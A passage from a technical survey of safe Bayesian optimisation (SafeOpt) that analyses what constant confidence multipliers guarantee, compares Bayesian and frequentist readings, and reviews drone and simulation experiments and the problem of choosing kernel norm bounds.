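Lahr and colleagues timed the methods on a simulated quadrotor with an unknown two-dimensional acceleration and wind that was stronger horizontally than vertically. With 100 measurements of both components, the full convex program took 0.66 seconds on average and 100 steps of gradient descent took 1.5 seconds, with almost identical results. With 1,000 measurements, the convex program averaged 303 seconds and gradient descent 5.1 seconds, but gradient descent had not fully converged. It reached 0.15 on average, on a scale where 0 is the optimal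 bound and 1 is the bound without any data. The 2021 method took 0.02 seconds with 100 measurements and 2.7 seconds with 1,000, but it cannot use the direction of the wind and ended at about 0.2 on the same scale.

SafeOpt would have to repeat such a calculation for every candidate after every trial, although only the lower bound is needed to check safety. This is practical for a few dozen drone flights and a moderately sized grid. The experimenter can also discard readings to save time, even after seeing their values, because any subset of the data gives a valid interval when the noise has a hard limit.

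## What a constant multiplier promises

Most people who run SafeOpt set the multiplier to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who used 2 for the drone, justify this by saying that a constant "roughly corresponds to bounding the failure probability per iteration", as opposed to bounding it over the whole run. They give no derivation. A short derivation shows that the claim is exact under the Bayesian reading, but the claim is false under the frequentist reading.

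### The chance that one trial is unsafe

Suppose f is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior and the noise is normal with variance λ. Given the first t − 1 readings, the value of f at any candidate x then has a normal distribution with mean μ_{t−1}(x) and standard deviation σ_{t−1}(x). The algorithm chooses x_t from those readings alone, so given the readings x_t is a fixed point, and

P( f(x_t) < h | readings ) = Φ( −(μ_{t−1}(x_t) − h) / σ_{t−1}(x_t) )

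where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The algorithm certified x_t because μ_{t−1}(x_t) − βσ_{t−1}(x_t) ≥ h. The fraction is therefore at least β, and the probability is at most Φ(−β). This holds for every possible set of readings, so it also holds on average over them.

The guarantee does not depend on the number of candidates, because the posterior distribution at each candidate already takes every reading into account and stays the same whichever candidate the algorithm chooses next. This holds even though an algorithm that screens 1,000 candidates has 1,000 chances to be misled by a lucky reading.

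The guarantee from a constant multiplier applies only to the setting the algorithm tries. With a multiplier of 2, if 1,000 certified settings all had lower bounds exactly at the threshold, about 23 would be unsafe on average. An engineer who tells an operator to use any setting in the safe set is promising much more than this guarantee covers.

The derivation needs four conditions:

- The prior and the noise model are correct.
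- The kernel's hyperparameters, such as its length-scale and prior variance, stay fixed during the run. If the software refits them after each reading, the formulas treat estimates as if they were known values, and the normal distribution above is no longer the right one. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix them before the first flight for this reason.
- The algorithm uses only the current interval and does not intersect it with earlier ones.
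- A setting qualifies through its own lower bound. A Lipschitz constant L certifies a setting through a neighbour's bound, which adds the chance that f is steeper than L. For a typical random draw that chance is never zero, although Srinivas and colleagues work with kernels for which it shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of exp(−(L/b)²), where b depends on the kernel.

The algorithm that tuned the drone meets the last three conditions. Whether it meets the first is a question about the drone.

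### From one trial to a whole run

The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe trial is at most the sum of the probabilities that each trial is unsafe. The last column uses the length of the spinal-cord study by Sui and colleagues.

| Multiplier | Limit per trial | Sum over 30 trials | Sum over 564 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 68% | above 100% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 4% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

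The same sums limit the expected number of unsafe trials. With a multiplier of 2, thirty trials contain at most 0.68 unsafe ones on average, and 564 trials contain at most 12.8. If the readings had no noise, the algorithm would learn immediately whether each trial was safe, and the limit on the probability of at least one unsafe trial in thirty would fall from 68 to 50 per cent (1 − 0.977³⁰). With noisy readings, a failure can go unnoticed, so only the limit found by adding the probabilities, 68 per cent, is guaranteed.

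An experimenter who knows the number of trials in advance can divide the acceptable total failure probability by that number and choose the multiplier to match. Over thirty trials, a total of 5 per cent allows 0.167 per cent per trial, which requires a multiplier of 2.94. A total of 1 per cent requires 3.40. Two papers on active learning, where the aim is to learn a model of the system rather than find its best setting, prove this rule for their own algorithms. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) divides the total failure probability by the number of planned trajectories and calls the result a "useful rule of thumb". Its theorem assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are already correct after the first safe trajectories. *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* (2021) derives the same rule by the same calculation.

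A trial with q safety constraints can fail in q ways, so its failure probability is at most qΦ(−β), whether or not the constraints are correlated. When Berkenkamp and colleagues had the drone fly in a circle, they limited its tracking error and its angular velocity about two axes. If these count as three constraints, a multiplier of 2 limits the failure probability to 6.8 per cent per flight. Limiting it to 5 per cent over thirty such flights would need a multiplier of 3.26.

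### Why the true rate is usually lower

A setting whose lower bound lies exactly on the threshold fails with probability Φ(−β), but most trials have some margin and are less likely to fail. In the running example, after one reading of 1 at the seed, with candidates 0.1 length-scales apart and a multiplier of 2, the farthest certified candidates are 0.4 length-scales from the seed. The posterior mean there is 0.914 and the standard deviation is 0.395, so the threshold is 2.31 standard deviations below the mean and the probability of an unsafe trial is 1.0 per cent. That probability falls to 0.11 per cent at 0.3 length-scales and 0.0005 per cent at 0.2.

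SafeOpt gives up some of this margin early in a run, when it mostly tries settings at the edge of the safe set. Later trials near the best setting, where the mean is high and the standard deviation is small, carry almost no risk.

Repeating a trial at the same setting does not raise the probability that a run goes wrong. The value of f at a setting is fixed, so a second trial there is unsafe only if the first one was. The sum therefore needs to include only the first trial at each setting, and it can leave out the seed, which the experimenter already knows is safe. If thirty trials cover only twelve new settings, the limit for a multiplier of 2 is 27 per cent instead of 68.

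The algorithm can also use the exact probabilities directly. Before each trial, it calculates the probability that the chosen setting is unsafe, Φ(−(μ − h)/σ), and adds it to a running total. If it skips every trial that would take the total above 5 per cent, the probability of an unsafe trial anywhere in the run is at most 5 per cent. Each trial uses up only as much of the 5 per cent as its own risk, whereas a constant multiplier of 2.94 allots the same share to every trial. This method depends just as heavily on the prior being right.

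### Schedules that grow

An experimenter who does not know how long the run will last cannot divide δ equally among the steps, but can give later steps smaller shares. The shares that Srinivas and colleagues use, 6δ/(π²t²) for step t, work here too, with β_t set to the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the share. The probability that every trial is safe is then at least 1 − δ.

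Their own schedule also divides each share among all N candidates:

β_t² = 2 ln( N t² π² / (6δ) )

For δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000 the two schedules give:

| Step | Covering the setting tried | Covering all 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 3.84 | 5.76 |
| 100 | 4.85 | 6.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.70 | 7.19 |

The values in both columns grow slowly because the tail of a normal distribution is thin. Making an event a hundred times rarer adds only about 1 to the multiplier.

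Srinivas and colleagues use the larger values in the last column to bound regret rather than to ensure safety, which requires comparing each trial with the true optimum. The position of the optimum depends on f and not just on the readings, so the argument for a single chosen setting does not apply, and the interval has to hold at every candidate. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) use the formula for a safe algorithm with separate objective and safety functions. Like the drone version, this algorithm certifies settings by their lower bounds alone. The regret bound needs the intervals of both functions to hold, which puts an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm and raises the multiplier at step 100 from 6.51 to 6.62.

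On a continuous domain N is infinite, so Srinivas and colleagues use grids that get finer with each step, together with the limit on the slope of random draws. For the squared exponential kernel on a range of two length-scales, their formula gives about 7.3 at step 100. The schedule in the middle column works unchanged on a continuous domain.

On a finite grid, the multiplier need not grow to keep the risk of an unsafe trial low. Each candidate has only one first trial, so the probability of an unsafe trial in an endless run is at most NΦ(−β). A constant of 4.26 limits this probability to about 1 per cent with 1,000 candidates, and 3.29 does the same with the seed and twenty other candidates. This bound applies only to trials. No constant can guarantee that the intervals hold throughout an endless run, because if the algorithm keeps measuring the same setting, the error there in posterior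 standard deviations eventually exceeds any fixed number, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

Srinivas and colleagues also departed from their own formula. In simulations with δ = 0.1 and functions drawn from the prior, they got better results after dividing the squared multiplier by 5, a factor they found by cross-validation. The multiplier then rose from 2.0 at the first step to 3.1 at the thousandth, close to the range of popular constants. Those simulations had no safety constraint, so the better results are not evidence that such values are safe.

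### Choosing the rate of violations

Once the guarantee applies to single trials, the experimenter can decide how often a trial may fail. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) builds an algorithm called HdSafeBO on this idea. It is intended for problems such as a simulated hand with thousands of control parameters. In a synthetic test with 1,000 parameters, SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points.

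The user chooses α, the probability with which each trial must be safe. The algorithm certifies a setting x if μ(x) + βσ(x) is at least the threshold, where Φ(β) = 1 − α. For α = 0.977, β = −2, which gives the ordinary lower bound with a multiplier of 2. For α = 0.5, β = 0, and the algorithm uses only the mean. If α is below 0.5, β is positive, and the algorithm certifies a setting if its upper bound is at least the threshold.

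Wei and colleagues used β = 2 on the upper bound in all their main experiments. By their formula, this guarantees only that each trial is safe with probability at least 2.3 per cent, whereas β = 2 on the lower bound would guarantee at least 97.7 per cent. On functions drawn from a Gaussian process, 81 per cent of the trials were safe, but a setting picked at random would be safe about 77 per cent of the time if the prior standard deviation was 1. The software also refitted the kernel after every iteration, which breaks one of the four conditions.

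Other tests suggest that the multiplier mattered little. On the simulated hand, values of β from 0 to 16 gave similar results. The algorithm also confines its search to a box around the best safe setting found so far, and removing this box worsened both safety and performance.

Wei and colleagues also bound the expected total amount by which unsafe trials fall short of the threshold. In the running example, with β = 2, thirty trials, 1,000 candidates and the earlier bound of 16.9 on γ_30, this limit is about 178, or 6 per trial. Values drawn from that prior rarely fall below −3, so the limit is too loose to be useful for a short run. An experimenter who wants a chosen violation rate without trusting the prior would need another approach, such as conformal calibration, which adjusts the rate to the observed violations.

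### One fixed function

If f is fixed and only the noise is random, the posterior mean at an untried setting can be wrong in the same direction every time.

Suppose the running example has only two candidates, the seed and a neighbour 0.4 length-scales away. Let f have norm 3, with the value 1 at the seed and −0.16 at the neighbour. With a multiplier of 2, the algorithm certifies the neighbour whenever the first reading at the seed is at least 0.865. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this happens in 91 per cent of repetitions. The neighbour then has the wider interval and could still be the optimum, so the algorithm tries it next. The second trial therefore has a failure rate of 91 per cent, compared with the Bayesian limit of 2.3 per cent.

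The two figures are consistent. Among random draws that equal 1 at the seed, 0.8 per cent are negative at the neighbour. The trial is unsafe in 91 per cent of repetitions for those functions and in none for the rest, so the average is about 0.75 per cent. The owner of a single machine has only one of these functions, and repeating the experiment does not average over the others. Fiedler and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that the number of failures with a multiplier of 2 varied enormously from function to function.

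If f varies faster than the kernel implies, errors can also recur within a run, because the posterior standard deviation is too small at every new edge of the safe set. Thirty trials at 0.135 per cent each then no longer add up to 4 per cent, because the 0.135 per cent is an average over functions drawn from the prior, which typically vary more slowly than f.

How far a per-trial limit survives depends on the norm. For settings chosen in advance and normal noise with variance λ, the earlier trade-off between bias and noise gives a limit of Φ(−√(β² − B²)) on the probability that the lower bound at one fixed setting is too high, provided B is below β:

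| Norm bound B | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 3 | Multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.23% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3% | 0.027% |
| 3 | no limit | 50% | 0.41% |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

So the per-iteration claim is a fair approximation for a function whose norm is well below the multiplier. Even this table overstates how well SafeOpt does, because SafeOpt chooses its settings in response to noise.

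The general bound, which allows for such choices, cannot produce the usual constants. With λ = R² the multiplier is B + √(2I_t + 2 ln(1/δ)). Since neither B nor I_t can be negative, it is never below √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 3.03 for δ = 0.01. A multiplier of 2 requires a δ of at least 13.5 per cent, and even then is possible only for the zero function and before any reading. After a single reading in the running example, 2I_t is 4.62, and no value of δ gives 2. A multiplier of 2 may still work for a particular function, because the formula is only an upper bound on what is needed, but the theorem does not justify using it.

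A larger regulariser λ lowers the floor on the multiplier. With λ = 1, R = 0.1, a norm bound of 1.5 and candidates spanning two length-scales, the multiplier stays below 2 for the first thirty readings at δ = 0.01, so a constant of 2 has the frequentist whole-run guarantee for those readings. But the larger λ also widens the posterior, and the algorithm needs five readings averaging 1 to certify the seed. With λ = 0.01 and the same norm bound, the multiplier is 5.2 and one reading is enough.

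### How intersection makes an error permanent

The original SafeOpt intersects its intervals for f(x) over time. Under a whole-run guarantee this does no harm, because if every interval contains f(x), so does their intersection. With a constant multiplier, some intervals may not contain f(x), and the algorithm still keeps the highest lower bound calculated so far, which is the one most likely to be wrong.

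In the example with two candidates, let the first reading at the seed be 1. With a multiplier of 2, the interval at the neighbour runs from 0.12 to 1.70. The algorithm then tries the neighbour and reads −0.16. The new interval runs from −0.29 to 0.10, which does not overlap the first, so their intersection is empty. A program that stores the highest lower bound so far keeps 0.12, and therefore keeps the neighbour in the safe set, although the current posterior gives an 84 per cent probability that it is unsafe. If the program uses only the current interval, it removes the neighbour from the safe set after this one bad trial.

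Repeating the seed many times before moving on does not help either. With the same function and a multiplier of 2.5, the first reading is high enough to certify the neighbour in 21 per cent of runs. The average settles as readings accumulate, so the current interval certifies the neighbour in only 7.5 per cent of runs after ten readings and practically never after a hundred. With intersection the share can only go up, so it stays at 21 per cent or more however much evidence against the neighbour arrives.

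In the Bayesian reading, the limit of Φ(−β) per trial no longer holds when intervals are intersected, because the algorithm may choose a setting that only an old interval supports. The limit of NΦ(−β) for the whole run still holds. When a candidate first qualifies, the probability that it is unsafe is at most Φ(−β), and summing this over all N candidates covers every setting the algorithm ever certifies. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is 3.2 per cent at a multiplier of 4, but at a multiplier of 3 it is 1.35, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Anyone who relies on a smaller constant should therefore use the current interval alone, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do.

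## How constant multipliers have fared in simulations and on robots

Most published experiments use a multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. Several of the examples below come from a list by Fiedler and colleagues.

| Multiplier | Used by | Task | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Berkenkamp and colleagues | Tuning a quadrotor's controller | Theory too conservative; a constant roughly limits failures per iteration |
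| 2 | Turchetta and colleagues (2016) | SafeMDP, exploration by an agent that moves from state to state | Theory too conservative, according to Fiedler and colleagues |
| 3 | Helwa and colleagues (2019) | A SafeOpt-type implementation | As above |
| 3 | Baumann and colleagues (2021) | Robot learning with a backup controller | As above |
| 3 | Losalka and Scarlett (2024) | Simulated drug trials, test functions and a pendulum | Theory too cautious; constants are common in the field |
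| 4 | Sukhija and colleagues (2022) | Tuning dynamical systems with many parameters | Theory too conservative, according to Fiedler and colleagues |

These reasons explain why people abandon the formula, but not why they choose a multiplier of 2 rather than 4. Under the Bayesian reading, the limit on the failure rate per trial is about 700 times higher with 2 than with 4.

### The claim that a fixed value is sufficient

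In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (February 2026) consider robots whose movements do not always end where intended, such as a rover that skids on sand or an arm that has to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. They write that two earlier papers, the one on SafeMDP and its 2019 successor on GoOSE, which explores towards a goal, "show that the usage of a fixed β_t is sufficient".

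Elsewhere, Shinde and colleagues tie the high-probability guarantee to a schedule for β_t from a theorem in the SafeMDP paper. They later write that a fixed value "of sufficient magnitude" can maintain safety in practice, and cite GoOSE as a demonstration. Fiedler and colleagues count SafeMDP's value of 2 among the heuristics that invalidate the guarantee. The citations therefore seem to support only the weaker claim that a fixed value worked in experiments.

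Shinde and colleagues assume that the safety function has a bounded norm but do not require the bound to be small, so no proof could show that a fixed multiplier is safe for every function they allow. Any fixed multiplier will fail for some functions of larger norm, as a multiplier of 2 did for the function of norm 3 in the earlier example.

For continuous state spaces, they also allow the robot to lower the multiplier when it gets stuck. Each reduction multiplies it by 0.99, down to a minimum. Starting from 2, the multiplier reaches 1 after 69 reductions, and the Bayesian limit per trial rises from 2.3 to 16 per cent. A search can stall because the intervals are too wide or because the robot has reached the true edge of the safe region. In the second case, a smaller multiplier leads the robot to certify unsafe states. One of their suggestions is to report the lower value to the user before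 the robot moves, which at least gives the user a chance to refuse.

### Thirty flights without an unsafe trial

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 to tune the two gains of a drone's linear controller over 30 flights, with each gain allowed to range from −0.6 to 0.1. They report that no flight performed below the safety threshold and that, with the best gains, the drone moved to its new position quickly and smoothly.

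This is a success for the algorithm, but it is weak evidence for a multiplier of 2. If each flight had independently carried the full Bayesian risk of 2.3 per cent, there would still have been about a 50 per cent chance of no failures in thirty flights. Thirty independent flights without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate per flight was below 9.5 per cent. The flights were also not independent, since they all tested the same function and many used similar gains.

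The experiment tested the multiplier together with a length-scale of 0.05, which was at the cautious end of the experimenters' estimate. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a length-scale shorter than necessary keeps the search safe but slows it down.

Suppose the model in the running example has a length-scale half the correct one. After one reading of 1 at the seed, a multiplier of 2 then certifies settings within 0.23 correct length-scales of the seed, instead of 0.46. With the correct length-scale, the algorithm would need a multiplier of 3.9 to be equally cautious. Someone who copies the drone's multiplier of 2 but fits the length-scale more closely may therefore be taking a much larger risk.

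The same paper reports a serious crash in another experiment. The algorithm was tuning the two parameters of a nonlinear controller, a time constant and a damping ratio, and at first the only safety constraint was on tracking performance. It started from a time constant of 0.9 and certified values as low as 0.3 as safe, which make the drone manoeuvre very aggressively. Berkenkamp and colleagues aborted the experiment after the crash.

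According to the paper, the tracking score rewards fast movement until the drone crashes, then drops abruptly. This drop violates the model's smoothness assumption, so the model could not predict the crash from good scores nearby. A larger multiplier might have delayed the crash, but it would not have fixed the model. Adding a second constraint, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, helped the algorithm stop expanding its safe set before it violated a constraint. Later experiments, in which the drone flew circles at up to 1.8 metres per second, also stayed within their limits.

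Losalka and Scarlett test a multiplier of 3 only in simulations. In one, the algorithm looks for the most effective combination of two drugs while keeping toxicity below a threshold. In another, it optimises a standard test function with three local optima. They observe no unsafe trials in either.

Both simulations are fairly easy tests. The readings have no noise, the safety function rises steadily with one of the variables, and the lowest value of that variable is always safe. The software also treats the length-scales and prior variance as trainable, so the per-trial guarantee from the previous section does not apply. Each experiment was repeated five times, and even five independent runs without an unsafe trial would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent per run.

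### How often two standard deviations miss the function

Fiedler and colleagues tested the multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions of norm 10, which they generated on the range from −2 to 2 using a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 readings at random settings and normal noise of variance 0.01. The model used the same kernel and length-scale. They counted a data set as a failure if the function left the confidence interval anywhere on a fine grid.

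On average, a function failed on 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. If all the functions had shared the same failure rate, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 45. The observed standard deviation is close to the largest possible with that average, about 4,453, which would require every function to fail either always or never. A standard deviation close to the observed one would arise, for example, if 22 functions always failed and the other 78 failed on 6.5 per cent of data sets.

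Hardly any individual function has a failure rate near the average of 27 per cent, so the spread matters to anyone with a single machine. From these figures, a function that fails on one data set has an 83 per cent chance of failing on the next, compared with 6.5 per cent for a function that passes.

Much of the failure probably comes from extrapolation. All the readings lie at inputs between 0 and 1, but the test covers inputs from −2 to 2, so three quarters of the range contains no data. More than a few length-scales from the nearest reading, the posterior mean is close to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1, so the confidence interval runs from about −2 to 2 whatever the readings were. A function that rises above 2 there fails in practically all 10,000 data sets, which is the all-or-nothing pattern in the results.

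The way the functions were built makes this likely. They come from the same kind of orthonormal basis as in the 2021 simulations, and for this kernel each basis function is a multiple of xⁿ exp(−25x²). Such a function is symmetric about zero, except that its sign flips when n is odd. Each peak between 0 and 1 is therefore matched by a peak or trough of the same size between −1 and 0, where there are no readings. For instance, with n = 10 and norm 10, the function peaks at 3.5 at both x = 0.45 and x = −0.45. The second peak is more than three length-scales from the nearest possible reading and well outside the interval.

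Extrapolation may not explain all the failures. In the 2021 simulations, multipliers close to 2 also failed far too often for some functions, even though the readings covered the same range as the test. The total of 2,727 does not separate failures between 0 and 1 from failures elsewhere. A separate count for that range would show whether extrapolation explains them all.

Noise seems to have caused few failures. If the regulariser had equalled the noise variance, a rough calculation suggests that noise alone would have pushed the function out of the interval at some point between 0 and 1 in about four data sets out of ten. This would have happened for every function, which does not fit the reported average and spread, so the regulariser was probably larger. In their main experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set it to R instead of R², which here would make it ten times the noise variance. If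 they did the same in this test, a multiplier of 2 would have done worse with the regulariser that practitioners usually choose.

In safe optimisation, an interval that fails far from the data does little harm. The lower bound there is about −2, so the algorithm does not certify those settings unless the threshold is even lower. The failures near the edge of the safe set are the ones that matter, and counting them requires running SafeOpt.

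### Three settings of SafeOpt on the same function

Fiedler and colleagues did this with another function of norm 10. They placed the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the steepest slope. Then they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with each of three multipliers, starting from safe settings chosen at random:

- With a constant multiplier of 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial.
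- With the valid formula from Real-β-SafeOpt, δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, no run did.
- With the same formula but the norm set to 2.5, 1,338 runs did, although the formula promised at most 100.

With 10,000 repetitions, the figure of 28.6 per cent is accurate to within about one percentage point, and zero failures implies a true rate below about 0.03 per cent. Both rates are for a single function, which is enough to show that a multiplier of 2 is not safe for all functions of norm 10, but not how common such counterexamples are.

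It was also not a typical function. The text introduces it simply as a randomly generated one, but the paper's summary table gives the same percentages as the worst results among 100 functions:

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
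| Valid formula, true norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |

Final performance measures how far the best setting found lies above the threshold, as a share of the greatest possible distance. Average failure rates are much lower than the worst cases. With a multiplier of 2 and runs of 20 trials, the length used in the main experiments, the Bayesian sum limits the failure rate to 46 per cent. The average is 3.95 per cent, less than a tenth of that limit. At least 14 of the 100 functions must have had unsafe runs to produce this average, because no function failed in more than 28.62 per cent of runs.

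The frequentist guarantee applies to each function separately, and in the middle row the worst function exceeded the 1 per cent limit by a factor of 13. The average, 0.859 per cent, is below the limit, so anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held despite the wrong norm.

That row is also the closest the paper comes to testing the popular constant 3. With the noise bound and regulariser both at 0.01, as in the main experiments, the noise part of the formula is small, so the multiplier starts at about 2.8 and stays below 4 for all 20 trials. Values in this range reduced the average failure rate to about a fifth of the rate with a multiplier of 2, without reducing performance. On one function, however, more than one run in eight still had an unsafe trial.

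### Comparing performance

Fiedler and colleagues decline to compare the performance of the valid formula with that of constant multipliers. One reason is their objection, described earlier, to constants found by trial and error. They add that choosing a constant arbitrarily or from past experience gives up hard safety and makes the method merely a cautious search. Either way, the two methods solve different problems, so comparing their performance would not be meaningful.

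This is a good reason not to rank them. If one unsafe trial could injure a patient, a final performance of 88.75 per cent does not make up for a failure rate of 3.95 per cent. But an experimenter who has yet to decide how strict the safety requirement should be needs to know the drawbacks of a strict one, which the summary table shows. On these functions, the valid formula lowered the final performance by about six percentage points and prevented nearly a third of the runs from starting, but none of a million runs included an unsafe trial.

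The size of the disadvantage depends on the threshold, the noise and other details of the simulation. The runs also used a Lipschitz constant taken from the true function, which is unknown for a real drone.

### Simulations against robots

In the simulations, the true function is known, so every unsafe trial is counted, and each experiment is repeated thousands of times. The robot experiments usually consist of one run, and the experimenters judge safety from noisy scores, so a flight slightly below the threshold can go unnoticed. Successful runs are also more likely to be published. The crash with the nonlinear controller was reported because the paper uses it to explain why a second constraint was needed.

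The simulated functions may be harder than real ones, because functions built from the orthonormal basis tend to be bumpy. Berkenkamp and colleagues expected the score of the drone's linear controller to be roughly quadratic in the gains, so it would have few bumps for the algorithm to miss. A short length-scale also protected the drone, while the simulated algorithms used the correct length-scale.

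The successes on robots are consistent with the simulations. With a multiplier of 2, 71 per cent of runs were safe on the worst of the 100 functions and 96 per cent on an average function, so a single safe run is likely in either case. To rule out the worst function's failure rate of 28.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the experimenters would need nine safe runs in a row on the same drone, each starting without the earlier data. To rule out the average rate of 3.95 per cent, they would need 75. Safe runs on other robots cannot count towards these totals, because each robot has its own function and the simulated failure rates varied widely between functions.

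## The norm bound and kernel that the formulas still assume

In those simulations, the valid formula kept every run safe when Fiedler and colleagues entered the true norm, but not when they entered a quarter of it. They knew the true norm because they had built the test functions. Someone tuning a drone has to choose the norm bound B without knowing the function, and if they guess B, the multiplier calculated from it is also a guess.

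### What B decides after one reading

In the running example, after one reading of 1 at the seed, the noise part of the multiplier is 3.7. The formula adds B to it:

| Norm bound B | Multiplier | Certified distance from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.18 length-scales |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 13.7 | none, and the seed itself fails |

The seed passes only if B is at most 6.2. The reading at the seed is compatible with every row. Noise stays within ±0.26 in 99 per cent of readings, so f is probably at least 0.74 at the seed. When k(x, x) = 1, a function's value never exceeds its norm, so the norm is probably at least 0.74 too. The reading sets no upper limit on the norm. If the experimenter chooses B = 1 and the true norm is 10, f may be as low as −0.82 at the edge of the certified zone.

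### Why data give only a lower bound

The smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of exact readings is √(yᵀK_t⁻¹y), so this is a lower bound on the true function's norm. The true norm can be much larger, because adding a function that is zero at every measured setting leaves the readings unchanged, however large that function is elsewhere. More readings raise the lower bound towards the true norm, but no finite number of them gives an upper bound.

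The lower bound may also rise too late. In the earlier example with two candidates, the function had norm 3 and was unsafe at the seed's neighbour. An exact reading of 1 at the seed shows only that the norm is at least 1. An exact reading at the neighbour raises the lower bound to 2.99, but taking that reading is the unsafe trial that a correct B would have prevented.

### Why engineering knowledge rarely gives an upper bound

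For one simple kernel, ordinary knowledge is enough. With the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on the range from −1 to 1, the norm is given by

‖f‖² = ½ [f(−1)² + f(1)²] + ½ ∫ (f² + f′²) dx

If f stays between −M and M and its slope never exceeds L, the norm is at most √(2M² + L²). An engineer might well know M and L. But this kernel allows very rough functions, so the posterior standard deviation grows quickly away from the data and the algorithm can certify few points as safe.

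The norms of smoother kernels depend on higher derivatives of f. The Matérn norm with ν = 3/2 involves the second derivative, and the squared exponential norm involves derivatives of every order. For the squared exponential kernel, the squared norm weights the squared amplitude of a component at ω radians per length-scale by exp(ω²/2). At ω = 5 this weight is about 270,000, so a ripple of amplitude 0.01 would contribute roughly 27 times as much to the squared norm as a very slow component of amplitude 1. The ripple would determine B, even though the noise in the running example would hide it and it would hardly affect safety.

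Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm and conclude that, in non-trivial cases, nobody can yet turn realistic assumptions into a numerical upper bound. They also reject choosing a very large B, because it is unclear how large is enough and the search may stall. When they raised B from the true value of 10 to 20, the share of runs that did not start rose from 30 to 68 per cent.

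### When the length-scale is wrong

A norm bound is meaningful only for a particular kernel, and the experimenter usually has to guess the kernel's length-scale as well. With the squared exponential kernel, f can lie outside the assumed space if the length-scale is too long.

Suppose f is a single kernel bump whose true length-scale is 1, so that its norm under the right kernel is 1. If the model assumes a length-scale of c instead, the squared norm becomes

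1 / (c √(2 − c²))

The norm is only 1.06 at c = 1.2 and 1.89 at c = 1.4, but it is infinite at c = √2 (about 1.41), where no value of B is large enough. On a finite grid of candidates the norm stays finite, because for any finite set of values the space contains a function that fits them, but it can be very large.

A length-scale that is too short does less harm, because the space still contains f, although the norm can increase. With half the correct length-scale, a norm of 10 becomes at most 14.1 for one parameter and at most 20 for two. B must be large enough to cover this increase for the formula's guarantee to hold.

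Matérn kernels that differ only in length-scale share the same function space, so a wrong length-scale changes the norm but never makes it infinite. For ν = 3/2 and one parameter, a length-scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8. Fiedler and colleagues tested an error of this size with Matérn kernels, and the valid formula no longer kept the runs safe. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but also report that the worst function had 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000, or 9.43 per cent. At least one of these figures is wrong, because an average cannot exceed the maximum, but both are far above the 1 per cent limit the formula is meant to guarantee.

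The type of kernel seemed to matter less. When Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a Matérn kernel and modelled them with a squared exponential kernel of the same length-scale, performance hardly changed, even though such functions lie outside the squared exponential kernel's function space.

### Refitting the kernel during the run

Software for Gaussian processes often re-estimates the length-scale as readings arrive. This invalidates the confidence interval, because the self-normalised inequality averages over functions drawn from a kernel fixed in advance, and a kernel re-estimated from the readings depends on their noise.

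The practical danger is greatest early on. Suppose the running example has two seeds 0.2 length-scales apart, and both give a reading of 1. The length-scale that makes these readings most probable is infinite, so the model treats f as constant. The standard deviation is then 0.071 everywhere. Even with a multiplier of 13.8, the lower bound is 0.02 at every candidate, so two readings would certify the whole search range. Limiting the length-scale to a plausible interval reduces the error but does not restore the guarantee.

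A more cautious approach is to fix a short list of kernels before the run, each with its own norm bound, and to certify a setting only if it passes the safety test under every kernel on the list. The guarantee then holds if at least one pair of kernel and norm bound is correct.

### Estimating the norm during the run

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimate B from the readings and update it after each trial. They start from the norm of the posterior mean, which is easy to compute but usually too low. To correct it, they run SafeOpt on artificial functions with known norms, recording at each step the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the readings cover the domain. They then train a small neural network to predict the true norm from these records.

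During the real run, the algorithm checks the network's prediction with a second calculation. It generates random functions that fit the readings, averages their norms and adds a margin for having generated only finitely many. If the prediction is too small, the algorithm generates more random functions, and once their number passes a set threshold, it also multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

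They prove that an estimate that passes this check is at least the norm of f with probability 1 − δ, assuming that the norm of f is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. This assumption is a norm bound in another form, because the average depends on the user's choices of how many kernel bumps the random functions contain and how large their coefficients may be. The probability δ covers only the error from averaging finitely many random functions, and more computing time would make that error as small as desired.

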